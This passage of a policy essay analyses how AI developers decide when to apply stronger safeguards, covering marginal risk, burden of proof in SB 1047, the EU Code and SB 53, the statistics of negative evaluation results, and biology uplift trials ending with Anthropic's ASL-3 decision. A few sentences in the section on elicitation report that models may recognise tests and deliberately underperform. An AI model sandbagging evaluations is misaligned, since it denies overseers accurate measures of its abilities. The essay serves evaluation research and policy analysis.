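They applied this list to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study may still be correct, but does not on its own show that open models have increased the risk. They cited two studies on biological weapons in which a language model did not give people significantly better access to the information needed for an attack than the internet did. They added that information might not be the main obstacle.

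The method can also identify danger. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models can produce pictures of a specific person, some of these models run on a phone, and nobody can recall them.

One objection to marginal risk is that the baseline moves. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that every new model can look like a small step, and the problem gets worse when companies use each other as the baseline. If five companies release equally dangerous models in the same month, each can say that the other four had already made the harm possible. Defenders of marginal risk can answer that holding back one of the five would indeed have prevented very little. Both points seem partly right, which suggests that marginal risk is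 a reasonable test of what one company's restraint would achieve but a poor test of whether the industry is safe.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. The framework leaves open what to do when nobody has measured the marginal risk. They concluded that there was too little research to characterise that risk for several kinds of misuse, which doesn't mean the risk is low. A policy that allows release until someone demonstrates marginal risk treats an unknown risk the same as a low one.

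In July 2024, after receiving 332 comments on whether to restrict open weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency concluded that the evidence was insufficient to determine either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor the risks and keep the option of acting later.

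NTIA recommended allowing deployment by default, with monitoring. It recognised the risk that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might emerge only after someone had built or released the dangerous model. Late evidence is still useful when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can add classifiers or withdraw the model. It is much less useful once people have downloaded the weights. NTIA's reasoning therefore suits closed models better than the open models it was writing about.

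### Showing that an ability is absent

Critics of default-to-safe also object that no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. One response in 2023 to the idea of putting the burden of proof on developers was that requiring them to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt would ban AI development, because nobody could say what such a proof would look like. Another was that companies would end up reporting that they had spent a certain amount on red-teaming and found no problems, so "burden of evidence" would be a more honest term.

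Other industries don't prove absolute negatives either. A reactor designer shows that the probability of core damage is below a limit set in advance. The objection that developers can't prove a negative also depends on what happens when they fail to make their case. It is strong against a law that would forbid the release of any model not shown to be safe. It is weaker against Anthropic's 2024 rule, under which a company that fails to make its case may still release the model after adding classifiers and tightening security.

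The objection still holds in part. If developers can never rule out that a capable model has reached the threshold, every new model gets the stronger safeguards whatever the test results. Supporters of default-to-safe may accept that, but it would then be simpler to require the safeguards for every model above a certain size or general ability, and to use the tests to decide where the safeguards should be strongest.

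### What caution costs

Safeguards against biological misuse also block honest work, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask for the same laboratory protocol. If a model received a million biology questions a day, including a hundred from people with bad intentions, and a classifier wrongly blocked one honest question in two hundred, it would block about 5,000 honest questions a day to stop at most a hundred bad ones. Companies can block fewer honest questions by vetting researchers and lifting the filter for them. Vetting takes time, though, and it probably works better for a scientist at a famous institute than for a student at a small university in a poor country.

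Delays also do harm, which is hard to see because a patient who would have benefited from a discovery made three months earlier will never know it. Supporters of default-to-safe reply that a company can lift safeguards when better evidence arrives, whereas nobody can undo a pandemic. This asymmetry is real, but it supports their position only if the company keeps testing after release. Once the company has paid for the classifiers and its customers are used to them, it may have little reason to spend more money showing that they were unnecessary.

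Another worry is that cautious companies will fall behind. If one developer holds back a model and its competitors don't, its customers may move to a company with weaker safeguards. In 2023, some people who supported putting the burden of proof on developers worried that strict rules would stop a responsible company from being the first to build very powerful AI. But any company can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none will hold back. A law that binds every developer would remove much of this problem, at least where it applies. Without such a law, the argument is quite strong, and Anthropic relied on a version of it when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

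### A rule for deciding

Both sides are arguing about the same few quantities: how likely the danger is, how bad it would be, how much the safeguards would help and what they would cost. One simple rule combines them. Apply the stronger safeguards if

p × H × s > C

Here p is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, and H is the expected harm if it does and the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. The stronger safeguards would prevent a share s of that harm, at a full cost of C, including blocked research and delay. The company should apply them if p is above C / (H × s).

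H must account for the chance that nobody ever misuses the ability. If an attack would do $10 trillion of damage, and releasing a model with the ability has a 1% chance of leading to such an attack, H is $100 billion. Safeguards that prevent 80% of this expected harm are worth $80 billion if the model has the ability and nothing if it doesn't.

If the safeguards cost $50 million, perhaps because they consist of a classifier on a narrow set of questions, the cut-off is about 0.06%. If they cost $10 billion, because the company must keep its main product off the market for months, the cut-off is 12.5%. Two people who both put p at 2% would disagree about what to do if one was thinking of the classifier and the other was thinking of the delay.

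The cut-off moves just as much when the other inputs change:

| Assumptions | Cut-off if safeguards cost $50 million | Cut-off if safeguards cost $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| H is $100 billion, 80% prevented | 0.06% | 12.5% |
| Attackers usually get round the safeguards, so only 10% prevented | 0.5% | 100% |
| Other models already make 90% of the harm possible, so H is $10 billion | 0.6% | Never worth it |
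| The harm is ten times larger, so H is $1 trillion | 0.006% | 1.25% |

The marginal-risk argument amounts to a claim that H is small. Collman and colleagues doubt safeguards, which amounts to a claim that s is small. A small s by itself makes safeguards seem less worthwhile, but Collman and colleagues reach a stricter conclusion because they also consider stopping, an option this rule leaves out.

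One can also use the rule to work out the safeguard cost that a standard of proof implies. A company that adds safeguards only when a model more likely than not has the dangerous capability uses a 50% cut-off. For $80 billion of preventable harm, that cut-off makes sense only if the safeguards cost $40 billion.

It also shows when a test could change the decision. Suppose that before testing the company puts p at 5%, and that a harmless model always passes the test. If safeguards cost $50 million, a pass brings p below the cut-off only if a dangerous model would pass less than about 1.2% of the time. An uplift study with forty volunteers cannot show that the rate is that low, so the company should keep the safeguards. If safeguards cost $10 billion, 5% is already below the cut-off, and the company should release the model unless a test goes badly. On these figures, cheap safeguards lead to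 default-to-safe and expensive ones to default-to-deploy. People on the two sides probably often have safeguards of different costs in mind.

The rule doesn't account for who bears the harm, most of which would fall on outsiders. If the company expects lawsuits and lost business to cost it only 1% of the damage, then H is $1 billion from its point of view, and its cut-off for the $50 million safeguards rises from 0.06% to 6.25%. A company that sincerely follows the rule but counts only its own losses will release models without the safeguards society would want.

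Nor does anybody have a well-founded value for p. Testers can estimate it for abilities they know how to test, but the calculation leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. The rule also ignores how competitors respond, and it treats every choice as equally final, although developers can easily lift safeguards but can't recall open weights. For human extinction, if H has no upper limit, any probability above zero justifies any cost, a conclusion that hardly anyone accepts.

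### What lawmakers chose

California came close to putting default-to-safe into law. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times the number used for the most advanced models of the time, and models of similar performance. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the Senate Judiciary Committee, describes the March 2024 version, which required a developer to determine before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. The developer had to certify the determination to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

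A hazardous capability was one that made certain disasters, such as an attack with a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage, significantly easier to cause than they would be without access to a covered model. The definition thus included marginal risk, but the baseline excluded every model that the bill covered. A developer could not have defended its model by pointing to an equally dangerous covered model from a competitor.

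A developer that could not make the determination had to secure the model against theft, add a way to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. It then had to test the model after training and, if it still could not make the determination, put reasonable safeguards in place before release. It could not train or release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. A model without a determination therefore got the stronger safeguards, as it would under the rule Anthropic adopted seven months later.

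CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, called the requirements "confusing and infeasible" and wanted the federal government to deal with the issue. Its objection about feasibility had merit, because a developer cannot test a model before training it and would have had to argue from the results of earlier, weaker models.

The bill's standard became weaker over the following months. The marked-up text in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that by April the determination had become a "limited duty exemption". The test for it was the same, but the bill now authorised developers to make the determination and no longer required them to. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its own *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), proposed to drop the exemption. Every developer of a covered model, which now had to cost more than $100 million in computing,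 would have the same duties:

- to write a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- to assess the model before release and add reasonable safeguards
- to pass an outside audit from 2028

This removed the need to prove a negative. Some of the bill's supporters thought the change raised costs for developers of plainly harmless models without making anyone safer. The change also shifted the burden of proof. The March version required the developer to certify under oath that it could exclude the danger. The June version forbade release if the risk was unreasonable, and in a lawsuit the Attorney General would have had to prove that it was.

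In August the sponsors changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", according to their *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which a court asks whether someone acted as a careful person would have in the same position. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz told worried readers that nobody would ever have to "prove" anything. A developer with inconclusive tests could have released its model without determining whether the model was dangerous, provided that the developer had been careful and no unreasonable risk remained.

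The Assembly passed the bill with this standard at the end of August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Wiener called it a "light touch, commonsense measure" in a press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on 29 September 2024.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, puts more of the burden on the developer. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the Code is a recognised way to show compliance. Each company that signs the safety chapter writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as levels of ability that a model must not reach without further safeguards. It must apply them with a safety margin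 that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that work less well than hoped.

A signatory may proceed only once it has found the risks acceptable, so a company that cannot reach a conclusion has to do more first. The company writes its own criteria for what it has to show. The second draft had asked companies, where possible, to define their risk levels on a fixed scale that outsiders could compare across signatories, as Pistillo noted, and to give rough estimates of when each risk might arise. A common scale would have made it harder for a company to choose a lenient threshold.

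The Code also lets a company skip some of the work, including evaluation by independent outsiders, if its model is similar to one already judged safe. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and nothing else about it can suggest a new danger. This spares companies from proving the same negative again, which is sensible for a small update or for a company well behind the leaders. But if the first judgement was wrong, the mistake would carry over to every model compared with the reference model. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2026.

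California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The bill followed the recommendations of an expert group he had convened. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, it requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

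SB 53 requires a company to show that it has a framework and follows it, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The law doesn't require anyone to show that a model is safe or dangerous, so when evidence is unclear, it enforces whichever default the company has written down. Releasing an undetermined model under ordinary safeguards can be illegal for a company whose framework promises to treat such models as dangerous, and legal for a competitor that made no such promise. This makes existing promises harder to break, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

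## 2024 to 2026: What a negative test result can prove

Under either default, a company that has ruled out a capability threshold may release its model with ordinary safeguards. Its evidence usually consists of tests that the model failed. But a model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the test was poor, or because the testers did not try hard enough to elicit the ability.

### The argument behind "below the threshold"

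*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four ways to argue that a model is safe. A developer can argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if anyone could download it and remove every restriction (inability), that measures such as monitoring would stop it from causing one (control), that it could cause one but wouldn't (trustworthiness), or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe (deference).

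Developers mostly relied on inability, often without spelling the argument out, as Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Written out, it is a chain of claims:

- An attacker would need certain skills from the model to carry out the threat.
- The tests measure those skills.
- The testers brought out the model's full ability.
- The model still failed, by a clear margin.
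- Later improvements will not close the gap while the model is in use.

Goemans and colleagues applied the argument to cyberattacks. In one threat they considered, someone with technical training but no security expertise uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Testers give the model capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a practice system to find a hidden string. The developer must show that the model does not raise the amateur's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues also listed "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

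A developer can miss a threat. Goemans and colleagues suggested testing the easiest attacks, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This works for familiar attacks, but governments keep some methods secret, and nobody can test for attacks nobody has thought of. For new kinds of attack, their template relies on monitoring after release and an emergency plan to take the model offline, which a company has strong commercial reasons to avoid.

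The tests may also measure the wrong thing. To set a pass mark for the capture-the-flag challenges, the developer needs to know how amateurs and apprentices score without the model, and paid volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose tests the model does badly on. Even well-chosen tests of separate skills may miss what a model can do by combining them.

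Elicitation is harder to check. Clymer and colleagues considered supervised fine-tuning the best available method. Experts perform the tasks, and the testers train the model on the experts' solutions and then see whether it can do the tasks. If it can't, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have used too few examples, or the training may have gone wrong. The model might also be able to solve the tasks in a way the experts didn't demonstrate.

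A sufficiently advanced model might also underperform on purpose. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for models at the time. By 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought it likely that models recognise at least some tests as tests, and plausible that they could underperform on them deliberately.

Clymer and colleagues proposed measuring the margin with easier versions of the same task. A model that can complete only the easiest version is further from the threshold than one that can nearly complete the full task. The margin has to cover any improvements in performance that users discover after release. Righetti (2024), in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, gives the example of a security team at Google that combined GPT-4 Turbo with specialised debugging tools several months after OpenAI released the model. The model's scores on a cyberattack benchmark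 rose from between 5% and 25% to between 75% and 100%, depending on the task. Righetti also notes that Claude 3 triggered none of Anthropic's hard tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but that Anthropic estimated a 30% chance that it would trigger at least one within three months.

A rule-out therefore holds only for a limited time. Engineers in older industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out. They also assess how confident they are in each part of it. Goemans and colleagues treated their claims as either true or false, but suggested that developers attach probabilities to them. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the five claims, and the claims are independent, it can be only 59% sure that all five are true. To be 95% sure of all five, it needs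 to be about 99% sure of each. If any claim is false, the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe, though the model isn't necessarily dangerous.

Clymer and colleagues rated tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but expected the inability argument to fail as models improve. A system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the abilities being tested. Buhl and colleagues likewise expected developers of much more capable systems to base their safety arguments on safeguards instead.

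### What zero successes can show

Suppose that a model fails a task every time it tries. Its true success rate could still be above zero, and statisticians can calculate how far above. If the model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it will fail all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

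(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tries, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

The last two rows are calculations from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a study of tests for whether models comply with harmful requests. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests, a test with 313 prompts has a 73% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes nearly 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test suites in the study had 2,100. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a similar warning in medicine from 1983, when Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed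 that seeing no adverse events does not justify concluding that there is no risk.

Whether a 1% success rate matters depends on the threat. An attacker who can try 500 times has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. This is a serious problem in hacking, where the attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked. It is probably less serious in biology, where a novice with 500 different answers has no quick way to find the right one.

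The bound also applies only to the tasks the testers used. Suppose a model fails all 30 tries at each of ten challenges. The 300 failures suggest a success rate of at most 1% on these ten challenges. But if the developer wants to know what share of similar challenges the model could solve, it has a sample of ten, not 300. Even if the ten are a random sample, the upper bound on that share is about 26%. If the developer chose them because they were easy to grade, the test gives no valid bound on it.

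The bound also applies only to the tested set-up. A model that fails a task 30,000 times without a web browser almost certainly can't do it without one, but those failures don't bound its success rate with a browser. More tries make the estimate for the tested set-up more precise, but they don't make up for poor elicitation.

Outsiders often can't work out the bound from published reports. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares the zeros and near-zeros that developers have reported. One figure from OpenAI refers to repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counts tasks and gives the model 30 attempts at each, while Google allows 5 to 30 attempts depending on the difficulty. Readers can't simply enter these numbers into the formula as independent tries. If a company reports 0% without saying how many tries it ran or how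 it rounded, a reader can't be sure that the model never succeeded.

### Easy tests and hard tests

Developers can't ethically test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon from start to finish, so they have to use safer tasks as proxies. What they can learn from a proxy depends on how hard it is. Righetti proposed checking a rule-out by asking whether the test is clearly easier than the real threat and whether the model clearly fails it. If both are true, the model probably can't manage the real threat either.

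Passing an easy test proves much less than failing it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could seriously help an attacker. Say 98% of models with that ability would pass a certain written test, but so would half of the models without it. Failing the test would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 1%, while passing would raise it only to 33%.

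This is why quick written tests were useful for weak models and became less useful as models improved. If 95% of harmless models pass the same test, a pass leaves the probability that a model is dangerous at about 20%, where it was before the test. According to a METR (2026) post on lessons from a laboratory trial, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025. Once a model does this well on every quick test, the developer can't use those tests to rule out that it has reached the threshold, but the passes don't show that it has. The developer then has to run slower and more expensive tests or treat the model as undetermined.

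Harder proxies have the opposite problem, because a model that fails a test harder than the threat itself may still be dangerous. A model that completes a realistic, difficult task has shown real ability, which is why Clymer and colleagues considered it much easier to demonstrate a dangerous capability than its absence.

Developers can also treat the evidence unevenly in the other direction. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company that defines a threshold by a finished weapon needs evidence of nearly the whole process to say that a model has crossed it, but only one missing or uncertain step to say that it has not. The company can then treat any success on a proxy as suggestive but insufficient, which biases it towards concluding that the model is below the threshold. The post seems right about how people read such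 results, although one truly missing step is a good reason to rule out a threat if the attacker has no other way to complete that step. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing such bottlenecks, including acquiring materials and troubleshooting, but considering the results together.

### An audit of OpenAI's o1-preview tests

Righetti applied these two questions to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and raised its CBRN grade from Low to Medium. It ruled out High, which would have required safeguards before release, arguing that models could not replace the hands-on laboratory skills that novices lack. OpenAI was developing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released the model before the study was finished and relied on three written tests.

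| Test | o1-preview | Experts | Righetti's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 81% (final version) | About 79%, with internet access | Easier than helping a novice, but the model did not fail |
| Unpublished practical knowledge about pathogens | 69% (near-final version) | Not reported | Impossible to tell whether the model failed |
| Planning DNA cloning | 39% (near-final version) | 60%, with specialist software | A clear gap, but the test is hard and possibly beside the point |

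The cloning test was the only one with a clear gap between the model and experts. But its designers built it to test whether models could assist professional biologists, and some threats don't involve cloning. The model also had to answer each question in one go, without the software the experts used. The US AI Safety Institute later gave several models such software and saw no clear effect on their cloning scores, which is some evidence for OpenAI's reading. However, the test had only 41 questions. If OpenAI scored each question once, the model's score would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way from chance alone.

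Righetti also doubted that a model's score when it works alone shows how much it would help a person. On an earlier test with long written answers, novices scored 20% to 30% with only the internet and 50% to 70% with GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o alone scored about 0% on what looked like the same test, though the questions or grading may have changed.

Righetti could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of High and was not sure that OpenAI could either. But he praised the company for publishing enough to let outsiders check its reasoning, which other developers did less. In a reply, the developer of another biology test, BioLP-bench, pointed out that models with similar scores on one test could have very different scores on another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 48% on the protocol test and 7% on BioLP-bench, while GPT-4o got 53% and 17%. The developer suspected that the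 tests did not measure what people thought they measured. Another commenter replied that BioLP-bench might be harder, since experts and o1-preview both scored about twice as high on the protocol test. That would explain o1-preview's lower score on BioLP-bench, but not why Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored so differently on it after scoring similarly on the protocol test.

### Company reports in 2025

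The same problem was more widespread a year later. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually did not explain why their results indicated safety.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests for o3, which matched or beat experts on three and scored so well on the fourth that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its biological threshold, but it did rule this out for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It mostly did not explain what its pass marks meant. When it tested the earlier Claude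 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had said that one set of biology questions was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out ASL-3, but it used the same set in its Claude 4 report without repeating the warning.

None of this shows that the models were dangerous. Companies may have had good reasons for their conclusions and left them unpublished, perhaps because the details would help attackers. But that doesn't explain a missing human baseline, or why a company did not say which result would have changed its conclusion.

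Stein-Perlman also found cases where better elicitation changed the result:

- On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from one version of Claude Sonnet, while METR got 0.51 from the same version. Anthropic said that the scores were not directly comparable.
- Other researchers repeated Meta's cyberattack tests with better elicitation. On one set, the score rose from 5% to 100%.
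- Google DeepMind first counted one attempt at each AI research task and reported a score of about 0.15. When it allowed several attempts, the score was about 0.72.

These examples show that elicitation can change a score by much more than the sampling error that the rule of three covers. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that they are cherry-picked, so they don't show how large the typical gap is. Stein-Perlman agreed with Meta that its model did not have dangerous abilities, but the tests that Meta relied on could not support that conclusion.

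Others have tried to standardise the reports. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and recommended more transparency where developers still disclosed little. Better reports would let outsiders calculate an upper bound or notice a missing baseline, but they would not make a saturated test informative again.

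### A trial in a real laboratory

As AI models neared the maximum score on written tests, researchers turned to watching novices work in a laboratory. The earlier hands-on studies were small or short. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience carried out a procedure with bacteria.

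*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which has Righetti as a senior author, reports a much larger trial that ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The team recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The AI group used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off.

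The study's main measure was how many people in each group completed three laboratory tasks that together stood in for making a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio above one.

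The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

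After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any positive effect at about 86%. The interval includes both a moderate reduction in success and more than a doubling, so the trial did not establish whether AI helped.

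How much the trial can rule out depends on how large an uplift a company considers significant. A company with a threefold threshold could argue that the trial made uplift of that size unlikely for these models and these novices, but a company with a twofold threshold could not. Both sides of the dispute over defaults could therefore cite the same result.

The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

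The trial may also have understated what AI could do. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a novice could not easily spot. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The tasks were also simpler than the real process, and the team supplied the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

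Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result from computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with scores from experts using the internet, novices with AI beat the experts. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using the models' full ability. This does not contradict the laboratory trial, because writing a correct answer and keeping cells alive are different skills. But a company could have strong evidence of uplift or none, depending on whether it used only the computer study or only the main result of the laboratory trial.

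Even a precise estimate of uplift would not by itself give the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Nobody has measured how uplift in such a trial translates into outbreak risk.

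The result was also soon out of date. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Hong and colleagues published the trial in February 2026, and Anthropic cited it that month in rewriting its policy. By then, the participants' main models were at least eight months old. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and noted that newer biology systems made far fewer errors with DNA sequences, one of the places where the novices had got stuck.

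## May 2025: Anthropic activates ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 without proof that it was needed

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 after judging that the model was far enough below CBRN-3, its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches CBRN-3 when it can significantly help people with a basic scientific background, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon. Anthropic assumed that attackers would have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

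Anthropic also warned that it might be harder to show that its next models were below the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved on proxy tasks for making biological weapons and had given volunteers some uplift in trials. If progress continued, later models would soon approach or cross the threshold.

### Safeguards chosen before the results

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after that release, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next flagship model even if it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic wanted to be ready before the protections became mandatory. It also expected its first version of them to have faults and wanted to start fixing these early.

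On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a standard it had never applied before, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The company wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required ASL-3.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy made ASL-3 mandatory once the affirmative case had failed, but Anthropic also presented the activation as a choice, saying that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". Both descriptions can be true. The episode is a weaker test of the default-to-safe rule, however, because Anthropic had already built the safeguards and decided to use them by the time the rule applied. A harder test would be a finished model that fails its affirmative case while the safeguards are still months away.

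### What the biological tests found

Anthropic tested several versions of each model from different stages of training, including "helpful-only" versions without refusal training. Different versions did best in different fields, so the company gave its decision-makers the scores of all of them. One internal team ran the tests and wrote the Capability Report, and a second team criticised it.

Most of the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models were designed to rule out that a model had reached a capability threshold. Tests that could show that a model had reached one are harder to run because they usually involve human volunteers.

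Seven sets of tests dealt with ASL-3:

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Uplift up to 2.8x acceptable; 5x or more a significant added risk | 2.53x | 1.70x |
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Red-teaming by biosecurity experts | None fixed | Substantially more risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
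| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades the screening of orders | A usable design that evades several methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close to human level |

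In the uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write detailed plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, and the average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical error.

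Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to rule out ASL-3. This fits the margin that the policy required and also makes statistical sense. Anthropic gave the two scores behind the uplift as 25% and 63%, each plus or minus 13 points, but did not say what the plus-or-minus figures represent. If they are standard deviations among about nine people, a rough 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift is 1.8 to 3.7, which includes 2.8. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below 2.8. If the figures are instead 95% intervals for the averages, both models' ranges include 2.8, and the trial alone could not have ruled out ASL-3 for either.

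Unless scores on this trial could exceed 100%, no model could have reached the upper cut-off for ruling in dangerous capabilities, however dangerous it was. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a fivefold uplift over the control group's 25% would require a score of 125%. Anthropic's alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would require 105% if it means the difference between the two scores. Epoch AI also found no explanation of where the 5 and the 2.8 came from.

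The long virology tasks, which Anthropic developed with Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science, produced the most worrying scores. An AI agent had to design the workflow and write the laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen, and it succeeded only if it got every subtask right. On the first of the two tasks, Opus 4's best result in five attempts was 83%, above Anthropic's threshold for ruling a model in. On the second it scored 72%, in the middle zone where the company called for more evaluation.

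The experts who questioned the models for three days also found more risk in Opus 4. Several of Anthropic's outside testers said that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that someone could try to use the model to make something like COVID, and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. The newsletter Obsolete repeated the remark in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

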